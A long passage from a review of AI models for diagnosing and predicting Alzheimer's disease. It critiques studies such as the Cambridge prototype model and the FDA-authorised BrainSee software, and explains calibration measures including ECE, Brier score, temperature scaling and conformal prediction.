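A combined model improves on the scan alone if the cognitive tests catch people the scan misses. Kun Zhao's MRI models missed 223 patients with AD, classifying them as healthy. The study, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, used scans taken between 2005 and 2019 from seven datasets, and also included 1,662 healthy controls and 205 people with other neurodegenerative diseases. Zhao and colleagues tested the models within and across datasets and identified the people the models consistently misclassified.

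The missed patients make up 16% of the AD group. According to RSNA, some of them had better cognitive scores than people with MCI or even some of the healthy controls.

Different models failed on the same people, so a better image network alone may not help much. Ilya Nasrallah, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote a commentary on the study, sees the shared errors as a sign that the models rely on similar features. Nasrallah thinks much larger training sets are needed to cover the varied ways AD changes the brain, and notes that the models did worse on data unlike their training data.

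The 2022 study of new MRI measures had already found a similar group in ADNI. The AD patients whom its model classified as controls resembled controls on several biomarkers, but their amyloid scans were positive, so the researchers thought it less likely that doctors had mistaken another disease for AD.

The missed patients had relatively good MMSE scores, which limits how much a combined model can gain. The usual cut-off of 24 detects 87% of people with dementia, so if the 223 missed patients were typical, it would find 194 and leave 29. Because their scores are better than usual, it would find fewer. If it found only 40%, a figure chosen for illustration, 134 would remain undetected. A developer who multiplied the two error rates would be assuming that the scan and the test fail independently, and would greatly underestimate the number of missed patients.

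The MMSE would still help identify some of the 223 patients, since a better score than other patients' is not necessarily normal. RSNA's report does not give the number who scored below the usual cut-off. Clinicians diagnosed all 223, so something in the interview or the longer testing had pointed to Alzheimer's. Delayed word recall or an informant's account might identify more of them than the MMSE does, although either may have contributed to the diagnosis.

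Zhao instead concludes that a negative result from an MRI model does not rule out AD, and recommends a spinal-fluid test or PET for patients with worrying symptoms and a normal-looking scan. These tests measure amyloid and tau, and the missed patients resembled the detected ones on both. An MMSE score, like the scan, measures damage, and the missed patients had little of it.

To find out which additional test is worth its cost, a developer can list the patients with AD whom the MRI model misses, then count how many of them each candidate test detects and how many false alarms it adds among people without the disease. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because most of the patients a test detects are ones the MRI model already detects.

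## Predicting which patients with mild impairment will develop dementia

A model can match today's diagnosis by copying the rule that doctors used to make it. That shortcut helps much less with a diagnosis three or five years away, so prediction is a stricter test of what a model has learned. Patients also ask for these predictions. In Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, Kate Papp of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston says that clinicians are not very good at predicting how quickly a person will decline.

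### What a later diagnosis tests

Everyone with MCI in ADNI-1 met the same entry limits, so a model cannot use the cut-offs that separate CN, MCI and AD to predict which of these people will have dementia in three years. The Cambridge model described below, trained on ADNI data, predicted progression with an AUC of 0.84, whereas the clinical model of Brima and colleagues separated CN from AD almost perfectly in the same cohort.

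Some circularity remains, since a low first score puts a patient close to the cut-off for the later diagnosis. Suppose two people each lose 1.5 MMSE points a year, and clinicians diagnose dementia when the score falls below 24. The person who starts at 25 is diagnosed within a year, while the person who starts at 29 still scores 24.5 after three years. The first score predicts the three-year outcome perfectly here, although both people are declining at the same speed.

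A prediction based on how impaired a patient already is at the first visit can help a family that wants to know how much time is left, but it does not require a scan or show that the model can recognise a fast-moving disease. Developers can find out how much of a model's result comes from this starting point by comparing it with a model that receives only the first visit's test scores.

### A Cambridge model with three measurements

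Lee, Vaghari and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*, used data that an ordinary memory clinic could collect. Their model takes the patient's MMSE score, their score on the memory part of a longer test called the Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination, and the grey matter density of their medial temporal lobe, measured from an MRI scan. All three were adjusted for age, sex and education.

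They trained it on 410 ADNI participants with MCI. Of these, 120 progressed to AD dementia within three years and 290 kept the MCI diagnosis. The method places one typical patient, called a prototype, for each group in a space whose axes are the three measurements. A new patient x goes to the group whose prototype w is nearer, by the distance

d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

Training adjusts the prototypes and Λ, a three-by-three table of weights. Its diagonal entries give the memory test a weight of 0.40, the MMSE 0.31 and grey matter 0.29. The other entries weight pairs of measurements acting together. Because stable patients outnumbered the rest, Lee and colleagues trained 400 such models on equal numbers from each group and combined the predictions of the best 80 by vote.

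The results come from cross-validation within ADNI, in which each patient's prediction comes from models that did not train on that patient:

| Inputs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test, MMSE and MRI | 82.4% | 80.9% | 0.84 |
| Memory test and MMSE | 80.6% | 79.5% | 0.83 |
| Age, education and scales such as the MMSE | 75.0% | 75.0% | |

Among the 410 participants, the full model would identify about 99 of the 120 who progressed to dementia and raise about 55 false alarms, so roughly one in three positive predictions would be wrong. Without MRI, it would miss about two more of those who progressed and raise about four more false alarms. The difference in AUC between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.516).

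The last row, the comparison with usual care, shows the same kind of model with fewer inputs, so it does not measure how well doctors predict dementia. The version with the memory test but no MRI closes about three-quarters of the gap between this smaller model and the full one, so most of the improvement comes from the memory test.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with a logistic regression, which had a sensitivity of 63.0%, a specificity of 86.4% and an AUC of 0.82. The regression ranked patients almost as well as their method. Its lower sensitivity and higher specificity suggest that it mainly used a stricter threshold.

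### Follow-up in a Singapore clinic

Lee and colleagues then applied the finished model to 272 patients from UK memory clinics and 605 people from a memory centre in Singapore. They turned its output into an index, where below 0 means stable, 0 to 1 means slow progression and above 1 means rapid progression. In the UK group they could compare the index only with the diagnosis at the time, because follow-up diagnoses were not yet available. The model put 97% of the Alzheimer's patients in one of the two progressive groups, but also 91% of the patients with other neurodegenerative diseases. The index therefore seems better at detecting neurodegeneration in general than at distinguishing Alzheimer's from other neurodegenerative diseases.

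The Singapore group provides the real test of prediction. It included 387 people who were CN or had MCI at the first visit and whose later diagnoses were known:

| Group at first visit | People | Developed AD dementia within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Model: stable | 189 | 0.5% |
| Model: slow progression | 111 | 18.9% |
| Model: rapid progression | 87 | 41.4% |
| Clinicians: CN | 126 | 3.2% |
| Clinicians: mild MCI | 153 | 11.8% |
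| Clinicians: moderate MCI | 108 | 30.6% |

The model sorted people better than the clinicians' categories did. Its highest-risk group had 21 fewer people than the clinicians' but included about three more who developed dementia. Its stable group was about 50% larger than the clinicians' cognitively normal group, yet only one person in it progressed, compared with four in the clinicians' group. This is good evidence that a model trained on American research volunteers can rank patients by risk in an Asian clinic.

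The model's ADNI figures of 82% and 81% do not apply in Singapore. Treating both progressive groups as positive there would have caught 57 of 58 future cases but raised 141 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 29%. Counting only the rapid group as positive would have caught 36 of the 58, with a positive predictive value of 41%.

The gain was also uneven. Among people with mild MCI, those the model classified as stable progressed significantly less often than the group as a whole. Among people with moderate MCI, the model's groups did not progress at significantly different rates from the whole group. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the MCI patients classified as stable may have been misdiagnosed. That is possible, but a patient can also have Alzheimer's and not reach the threshold for dementia within three years.

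The University of Cambridge's press release, *Artificial intelligence outperforms clinical tests at predicting progress of Alzheimer's disease* (2024), called the algorithm "around three times more accurate" than standard care. The number seems to come from hazard ratios in the Singapore data, which measure how much faster one group progresses than another, not how accurate the predictions are. The index had a hazard ratio of 3.42, with a wide interval of 1.36 to 8.60, in an equation where the MMSE and grey-matter density were not significant. That comparison favours the index, which already includes both of those measurements and the memory test. When the model's three groups were compared with the clinicians' three, the hazard ratios were 2.84 and 1.98 respectively, and their intervals overlapped.

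### A second use, in a failed drug trial

The best-known follow-up, *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency* (Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2025), tested a version of the model that kept the MRI measurement but replaced the cognitive tests with amyloid PET and APOE4 status. This version was trained on 256 ADNI participants and separated people who stayed stable from those who declined with an AUC of 0.94.

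They then reanalysed AMARANTH, a trial of lanabecestat. Lanabecestat had lowered amyloid, but the sponsors ended the trial early because the drug did not benefit patients' thinking. The model sorted the participants into slow and rapid progressors from their first-visit data. Among slow progressors, CDR-SB worsened 46% less on the higher dose than on placebo. Rapid progressors showed no significant benefit.

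The team chose this analysis after the trial had failed, and using two doses, two groups and two cognitive scales gave them several chances to find a favourable result. Kourtzi, the senior researcher on both studies, accepts this limitation in *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* (Welchman and Kourtzi, 2025), which calls the reanalysis post hoc and recommends that future trials define their subgroups before they start. Welchman works for the company Prodromic.

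They also report that 60% of the slow progressors on placebo had become rapid progressors after two years. This suggests the index mostly measures how far the disease has advanced, as the first MMSE score did in the example of the two patients. Neither paper tests whether the original model, which uses cognitive scores, improves care in a memory clinic.

### BrainSee and its 198 patients

Darmiyan's BrainSee is closer to routine use. In January 2024 the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no existing equivalent. Innolitics' *BrainSee* reproduces the FDA's decision summary.

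The program is for people aged 55 to 95 with amnestic MCI, the form that affects memory. A clinician enters the patient's MMSE, CDR-SB, age and sex, and uploads an MRI scan, from which the software measures brain tissue volumes. It returns a score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means the patient resembles earlier patients who developed AD dementia within five years, whom the FDA calls converters, and a score below 50 means the patient resembles those who did not.

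Darmiyan tested the program on existing records from 27 North American sites. At each visit a panel of clinicians had diagnosed either amnestic MCI or AD dementia, and three physicians confirmed the final labels. The program uses the MMSE and CDR-SB as inputs, and clinicians usually rely on such scales to diagnose dementia. Its inputs therefore overlap more with the diagnosis it predicts than those of the Cambridge model, which did not use the CDR.

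| | Developed AD dementia within 5 years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 50 | 86 | 3 | 89 |
| Score below 50 | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 118 | 80 | 198 |

Sensitivity was 72.9% (95% interval 64.9% to 80.9%) and specificity was 96.3% (92.1% to 100%). The positive predictive value was 97% and the negative predictive value was 71%. Darmiyan's goal was more than 70% for both sensitivity and specificity, but the lower end of the sensitivity interval fell below that. The FDA accepted this because clinicians are likely to keep monitoring patients with false negative results, and because Darmiyan had tuned the program to avoid false positives.

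The specificity estimate comes from 80 people, three of whom the program misclassified. The published confidence interval extends to 100%, but the true specificity cannot be 100% because the program made errors. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to proportions near 100%, runs from 89.5% to 98.7%.

Age alone was somewhat predictive. In this sample, 33% of the youngest group developed dementia, compared with 81% of those aged 85 to 94. Predicting dementia for everyone aged 75 or over would have had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 68%. BrainSee did much better than this rule, but the FDA's summary does not compare it with the MMSE and CDR-SB alone.

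### The 209 patients without an outcome

Another 209 patients met the selection criteria, but Darmiyan left them out because their outcome was undefined. Most had not completed five years of follow-up because they had joined too late, withdrawn, missed visits or lost contact.

This rule counts a volunteer who develops dementia in the second year as a converter, but excludes one who still has MCI when their data end in the fourth year. These exclusions raise the share of converters, which was 60% among the 198 patients included. If none of the 209 excluded patients had developed dementia within five years, the share among all 407 eligible patients would have been 29%.

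The exclusions may also have inflated the specificity. The 80 non-converters had stayed free of dementia and kept attending for five years, so they were probably among the most stable patients. Someone who stopped attending after three years because travel had become too hard is harder to classify. The Singapore analysis handled incomplete follow-up better by using a survival method, which counts each person for as long as clinicians observed them.

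The two possible diagnoses also don't clearly cover people who return to normal or develop another kind of dementia. In studies of MCI, many people return to normal, and a doctor using BrainSee cannot exclude them in advance.

### When fewer patients progress

The positive predictive value of 97% applies to a group in which 60% developed dementia. A general practice would see a lower share. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients if BrainSee's sensitivity stayed the same:

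| | 60% progress | 20% progress | 20% progress, specificity 92.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 437 | 146 | 146 |
| Wrongly flagged | 15 | 30 | 63 |
| Positive predictive value | 97% | 83% | 70% |
| Negative predictive value | 70% | 93% | 93% |

At the lower end of the Wilson interval, the positive predictive value would fall to 63%. A low score would become more reassuring, since only 7% of low-scoring patients would develop dementia, compared with 30% where progression is common.

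A rate of 20% is plausible for a less selected group. In the Singapore data, about a fifth of the people with MCI developed dementia within three years. At that pace, about 30% would develop it within five years, and BrainSee's positive predictive value would be 89%. The Cochrane estimate for clinical samples, 10% to 15% a year, implies 41% to 56% over five years, which is closer to the rate in Darmiyan's sample. Specialist clinics can therefore expect a higher positive predictive value than general practices. Darmiyan markets the program to both.

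### Why a score of 70 is not a 70% chance

Alzforum called BrainSee's output a probability and said a score of 70 means a 70% chance of dementia within five years. The FDA instead calls it a similarity score, which places a patient between two reference groups.

Two patients who equally resemble people who progressed to dementia can have different probabilities of developing it, because the probability also depends on how common progression is in each patient's clinic. Suppose that scores around 70 are three times as common among people who will develop dementia as among people who will not. A patient who scores 70 then has an 82% chance of developing dementia in a clinic where 60% of patients progress (odds of 4.5 to 1), but a 43% chance in a clinic where 20% progress (odds of 0.75 to 1).

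Darmiyan's own results also show that the scores do not behave like probabilities. Of the 89 patients with scores above 50, 97% developed dementia. If the scores were accurate probabilities, nearly all of those patients would have scores in the high nineties. A threshold chosen to avoid false positives is also unlikely to correspond to a 50% risk.

The FDA's summary does not give the share of patients who progressed at each level of the score. The validation counts scores of 51 and 99 equally as positive, although the labelling warns doctors that scores near 50 are ambiguous. A clinician therefore cannot use the published evidence to convert a score of 70 into a risk of progression.

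### Conditions attached to the authorisation

Of the 198 patients, 178 (90%) were white, seven were Black, seven were Asian, five were multiracial and one was of unknown race. Only three Black patients developed dementia, too few to estimate sensitivity in that group. The FDA acknowledged that BrainSee might perform differently in groups that had few patients in the study.

Darmiyan also watched 15 clinicians from neurology, geriatrics, psychiatry, family practice and internal medicine use the software on realistic cases. Most completed all eight critical tasks, but there were three errors in which a user misunderstood either the output or which patients the program is intended for. A news site that covers Alzheimer's research has also misread the output, mistaking the score for a probability. The FDA lists overreliance on the output among the risks, and the labelling tells doctors not to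 base decisions on the score alone.

As a further condition, the FDA required a study after the product's release. The study must include Black, Asian, Hispanic and other minority patients, people with less education, people with other illnesses, and patients from community clinics. It must also record what happens to patients who receive a wrong result, including harm from treatment.

Darmiyan announced in May 2025 that the FDA had approved the plan for a seven-year study (Darmiyan, 2025). The company will use data from community clinics, hospitals and research collections including NACC, ADNI, OASIS and HABS-HD. HABS-HD has the diversity that the first study lacked, but its staff use the CDR-SB to help assign diagnoses, so a test there would have the same overlap between input and outcome. The research collections are also useful only if Darmiyan did not train the program on the same people,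 since the FDA requires independent test data.

The study's progress is hard for outsiders to follow. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists 21 active orders for follow-up studies of devices, the latest from January 2026, but none for Darmiyan or BrainSee.

### Predicting the test scores from the scan

BrainSee needs a CDR-SB score, which requires a trained rater. The San Francisco model that Krigel described needs no cognitive tests. In *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan*, Ma, Pabalan and colleagues (2026) give it one MRI scan and the patient's age, sex, years of education and marital status. It predicts the patient's score on the 11-task version of ADAS-Cog, now and up to three years later. It is not given any test scores, so it cannot simply copy them.

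The image part learns anatomy by outlining grey matter, white matter and fluid in 1,008 scans of healthy young adults before it learns about cognition. A second model, built from decision trees, uses the four facts and the tissue volumes. The final prediction gives the image part about 70% of the weight.

Ma and colleagues used 1,950 ADNI participants and held back 195 for the final test. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictions explain. Predictions from demographic data alone reached at most 0.27. A simple image network reached 0.42 and the full model 0.82, with an average error of about 2.5 points where the average score was 10.4. A version of the image part that also received the demographic data reached only 0.68. The gain from 0.68 to 0.82 needs replication, because adding a weaker model based largely on the same data seldom improves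 a prediction that much.

Future scores are harder to predict. The model estimates a rate of change α for each person and applies it to the starting score:

future score = starting score × e^(αT)

Here T is the time since the first visit. With a starting score of 10 and an α of 0.2 a year, the predicted score after two years is 14.9. When the starting score was also estimated from the scan, R² was about 0.6 at two years and 0.5 at three.

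These figures overstate how well the model predicts decline. People who score badly now will mostly score badly in two years, so a model that estimates the current score well will also predict much of the future score, even if it cannot identify who will get worse. The ADNI sample also includes healthy people and people with dementia, and this wider range of scores makes R² higher than it would be among people with MCI alone. Ma and colleagues found that predictions of current scores were least accurate for the MCI group, and they say separating stable from progressive MCI "remains an open challenge".

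They also removed participants with MCI or AD whose scores improved over time, attributing the improvement to noise in the testing. Some of it may be noise, but some people with MCI do get better, for instance when a depression lifts. A clinic cannot know at the first visit who will improve, so it cannot select the group to which the published accuracy applies.

The external test used 331 healthy people from Dallas, aged 25 to 93. The model estimated their current scores with an R² of 0.63. This shows that it can work on scans from another study, but not that it can predict decline in another study's patients.

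Meglio (2026) reports in *New Deep Learning Tool Forecasts Alzheimer Disease Progression From Baseline MRI* that Ashish Raj, the senior researcher, sees the earliest visits for suspected dementia as the most practical place to use the tool. Its advantage over a ten-minute MMSE is small there, but larger in clinics that have a scanner and no one who can give the longer tests. Ma and colleagues also suggest using it in emergency departments, where a confused patient may arrive with no records and doctors must tell temporary delirium from dementia. A test score is unreliable there, but a score predicted from the scan could show what the patient's thinking was probably like before the confusion began.

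### What the scan adds to the scores

The San Francisco result shows that a scan contains information about cognition, but not that the scan adds anything once a clinician has tested the patient. In the Cambridge study, adding the scan raised AUC by 0.01, and other evidence also suggests that the benefit is small.

Two open competitions invited research groups to forecast decline from the same data. Ma and colleagues report that in one, DREAM, neither genetic nor imaging data was clinically useful for predicting cognition. In the other, TADPOLE, entrants had MRI, PET and other biomarkers. They forecast ADAS-Cog less accurately than diagnosis, and even the best entry did no better than a simple regression or informed guessing. Meta-analyses cited by Ma and colleagues found that MRI added little to clinical and cognitive measures for classifying patients. *DeepAD* (2022) compared how well single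 types of data predicted later CDR-SB, MMSE and ADAS-Cog scores. Clinical data, which included scores from the first visit, predicted all three best.

*Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?*, a review, reports AUCs of up to 0.9 for models that combine MRI, spinal-fluid tests and cognitive scores, and about 0.7 to 0.8 for risk scores built from routine clinical data. This difference does not show how much MRI adds, because the spinal-fluid tests could explain it and the two kinds of model came from different groups of patients. In *Brain-age is associated with progression to dementia in memory clinic patients*, Biondo, Jewell and colleagues found that a person's "brain age", which software estimates from a scan, was linked to later dementia in patients in routine care. This link does not show that the scan improves prediction, because the patient's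 test scores may already provide the same information.

Darmiyan published a comparison of BrainSee with hippocampal volume in 409 patients with amnestic MCI. BrainSee had a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 81.6%, compared with 65.0% and 78.2% for hippocampal volume. BrainSee also received the MMSE and CDR-SB scores, so the comparison does not show how much its image analysis contributes. A commenter from Stanford University told Alzforum that hippocampal volume combined with those two scores would probably perform almost as well as the full program. Darmiyan could test this on the same 409 patients.

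MRI may help most with people whose test scores look normal. In an independent ADNI group, Lee and colleagues measured how strongly their index correlated with later change in the Clinical Dementia Rating, with and without MRI. Adding MRI raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.31 among cognitively normal people, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 among people with MCI. The evidence for the first gain is weak, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.09 in a two-sided test.

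Adding the scan also led the Cambridge model to class more patients as stable. In the UK clinics, it did so for 79% of patients with functional symptoms or other cognitive disorders, compared with 60% when it had only the test scores. Many of these patients do badly on tests for reasons such as anxiety or poor attention, and a normal-looking temporal lobe is evidence against a degenerative disease. Their later diagnoses would show how often the classifications made with the scan were correct.

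## Measuring and correcting a model's stated confidence

To turn a score such as BrainSee's into a risk, a developer needs data on patients whose outcomes are known. Comparing these patients' scores with their outcomes shows how often each score is right. The developer can then use a simple formula to correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Few developers of Alzheimer's models take this step, according to *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026), a review of the field.

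### Why accurate networks are often overconfident

Accuracy depends only on which diagnosis gets the highest probability, so it does not change if the model gives 99% where 80% would be right. Nor does AUC. Training can even improve accuracy while making the probabilities less well calibrated.

Most networks learn by minimising the log loss, which for each patient is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the true diagnosis. At p = 0.90 the loss is 0.105, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.010. A network that already classifies every training patient correctly can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence. Large networks partly memorise their training patients, so near-certainty is justified for those patients but not for new ones.

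Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on them got worse. Its confidence ended up far above its accuracy, with an average gap of 12.7 percentage points. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, as were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights.

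Brain-scan datasets are usually much smaller than photograph collections, which makes it easier for a model to memorise them. In *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, Pakravan (2026) trained a network on brain activity scans from 138 people to detect cocaine use disorder. The network was 80% accurate, but its confidence was off by 12.7 percentage points on average, and it gave some wrong answers with up to 95% confidence.

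Overconfidence is common but not universal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that recent networks, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. It also cites a proof that plain logistic regression can be overconfident even with plenty of data. Developers therefore have to measure each model's calibration.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

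To draw a reliability diagram, the developer sorts the test patients into groups by the model's confidence. Each group becomes a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a well-calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many patients each group contains.

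Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the group sizes into account. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of patients in group m and n is the total. Suppose a model diagnoses 200 patients:

| Patients | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
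| 40 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| 70 | 0.97 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.0245 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.092. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy, about 160 of its answers would be correct, but only 142 are. The gap is widest at 85% confidence, where a doctor should expect the model to be right 70% of the time.

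ECE usually checks only the probability of the diagnosis the model ranks first. Lane distinguishes this from class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of every diagnosis. If a model gives a patient 50% for MCI, 45% for AD and 5% for CN, the usual ECE checks only the 50%, but a doctor deciding whether to order an amyloid test also needs the 45% to be right.

### The Brier score and the calibration slope

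The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A patient to whom the model gives a 90% chance of AD adds 0.01 to the sum if they have it and 0.81 if they don't. Lower scores are better. If y records whether the model's answer was right, the 200 patients above have a Brier score of 0.192. Replacing each group's confidence with its true accuracy would lower the score only to 0.182, because most of the score reflects wrong or uncertain answers rather than miscalibration. A better Brier score can therefore come from better diagnosis, better calibration or both. With three or more diagnoses, some researchers add up the squared errors across diagnoses and others average them, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

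ECE also does not show whether the model is too confident or too cautious. The calibration intercept α and slope β do. They come from a regression of what happened on what the model predicted:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's probability and q is the observed frequency. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With α = 0 and β = 0.67, 88% of patients given a 95% probability have the disease, as do 12% of those given 5%. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the model overestimates everyone's risk. With α = −0.5 and β = 1, 71% of patients given an 80% probability have the disease, as do 13% of those given 20%. Statisticians often fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, so that the intercept measures only this overall shift.

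### What a low calibration error can hide

The ECE depends on how the developer groups the patients. Suppose a model classifies 50 patients with 70% confidence and is right for 60% of them, then classifies another 50 with 80% confidence and is right for 90%. Treated as two groups, they give an ECE of 0.10. Treated as one group, their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Very small groups have the opposite effect and make the ECE too high. A group of one patient at 70% confidence has a gap of 0.30 or 0.70 between confidence and accuracy, however well calibrated the model is. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) lists both the bias and the dependence on the number of groups among ECE's known weaknesses.

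A written description of a reliability diagram can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. *ADD-Net+* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.084 for an MRI model with four output classes. It describes the model as mildly overconfident at confidences of about 0.40 to 0.55 and close to the diagonal from 0.75 upwards. But the two low-confidence groups contain only 66 predictions, less than 15% of the test set. Slight gaps there cannot produce an average gap of 0.084, so the more confident predictions must also have gaps of several percentage points.

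Large errors on a rare diagnosis barely affect the expected calibration error (ECE), because it is an average over all answers. Suppose a model answers "not AD" for 900 of 1,000 people, with 98% confidence, and is right about 882 of them. It answers "AD" for the other 100, with 85% confidence, and is right about 55. The ECE is only 0.03, although the model's confidence in its "AD" answers is 30 percentage points too high.

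Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, report this pattern in models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model had an overall ECE of about 2% but was overconfident about many individual conditions, especially rare ones. But they calculate the error for each condition by grouping patients according to whether they truly have it, which can make even a perfectly calibrated model look bad. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, and 30 of them turn out to have the condition. For those 30, the model answered "no" with 70% confidence and was wrong every time, a gap of 0.70 between confidence and accuracy. Grouping patients by the model's answer, as in the earlier example, avoids this problem.

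A useless model can also have a perfect ECE. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 people have AD, a model that gives everyone a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) makes the same point with a model that labels every animal a cat. The 10% model's Brier score of 0.09 also looks good, so developers should compare a model's Brier score with that of a model that gives everyone the base rate.

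### How uncertain the estimate is

Even a perfectly calibrated model tested on the same four groups of patients would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, because each group's accuracy varies by chance and ECE counts gaps in either direction. The 0.092 in the example is more than chance would usually produce, but it is probably higher than the model's true calibration error.

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) examined a real model that uses MRI measurements and demographic data to tell people with AD from healthy controls. They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. By this measure the example of 200 patients scores 0.099 instead of 0.092. They also removed most of the upward bias by multiplying the errors of different patients within each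 group instead of squaring the group's average error, so that chance errors cancel out over many patients.

Sun and colleagues estimated the Alzheimer's model's calibration error at 4.5%. The bootstrap, which recalculates the error on many random resamples of the test patients, gave an interval from 3.0% to 11.3%. This interval excludes zero, so a developer would conclude that the model was miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues' own method gave an interval from 0% to 8.3%, which includes zero.

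Their simulations favour the second interval. With 100 patients and a small true error, the bootstrap interval contained the true value much less often than it should have. A likely reason is that resampling repeats some patients and omits others, and the measure counts the extra unevenness as miscalibration. This would also explain why the bootstrap interval extends so far above the estimate. But an interval from 0% to 8.3% does not show that the model is well calibrated, because an error of 8% would matter to a doctor. Nor can a test set like this one show that a model with an ECE of 4% is better calibrated than one with 6%.

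### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw score z for each diagnosis by the same number T before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(z / T)

The developer chooses the temperature, T, that gives the lowest log loss on patients the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. With two diagnoses and T = 1.5, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing that score by 1.5 gives 1.96, which converts back to a probability of 0.88. The highest-ranked diagnosis stays the same for every patient, so accuracy does not change.

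This single number reduced ECE from 12.7% to 1.0% for Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network. A more flexible method with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised ECE to 20.1%, because it fitted the quirks of the 5,000 pictures used for the correction. A developer with a few hundred patients has even less reason to choose a flexible method.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk, since with two diagnoses it always leaves 50% at 50%. Platt scaling can, because it also learns a shift:

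p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

For a binary diagnosis, the fitted a is the calibration slope and b is the intercept. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b = 0 and a = 1/T. The intercept matters most when a model moves to a clinic where the disease is rarer.

Both methods need enough patients from every diagnostic group. Tanzi and colleagues tried Platt scaling on a model that combined predictions from scans and blood tests for 881 people, of whom 512 were CN, 272 had MCI and 97 had AD. They also tried isotonic regression, which replaces the formula with a rising series of steps:

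| Correction | Accuracy | Share of MCI patients found | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 45.6% | 0.032 |
| Platt scaling | 70.0% | 22.1% | 0.065 |
| Isotonic regression | 69.6% | 20.2% | 0.045 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but the corrected models missed about half the MCI patients that the original had found, and their ECE got worse. Tanzi and colleagues attribute this to the small, mostly CN groups used to fit the corrections. The original model was also well calibrated, which left little room for improvement. Its ECE was 0.032 on several hundred patients, so much of the remaining error could be due to chance.

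### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses, such as "MCI or AD", instead of a single answer with a probability. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, for example 10%, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients on average. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training.
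2. For each of them, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 patients and α = 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th smallest number is 0.72, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 28%. A patient with probabilities of 10% for CN, 55% for MCI and 35% for AD gets "MCI or AD", while a patient with 90% for AD gets "AD" alone.

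The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could swap places with any of the other 99 without changing the odds. The new patient's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. The assumption fails at a clinic with older patients or a different scanner.

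The 90% coverage is an average over many possible calibration groups, but a hospital will usually calibrate once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on microscope images of colon tissue. With ten calibration images, 19% of calibrations produced sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did.

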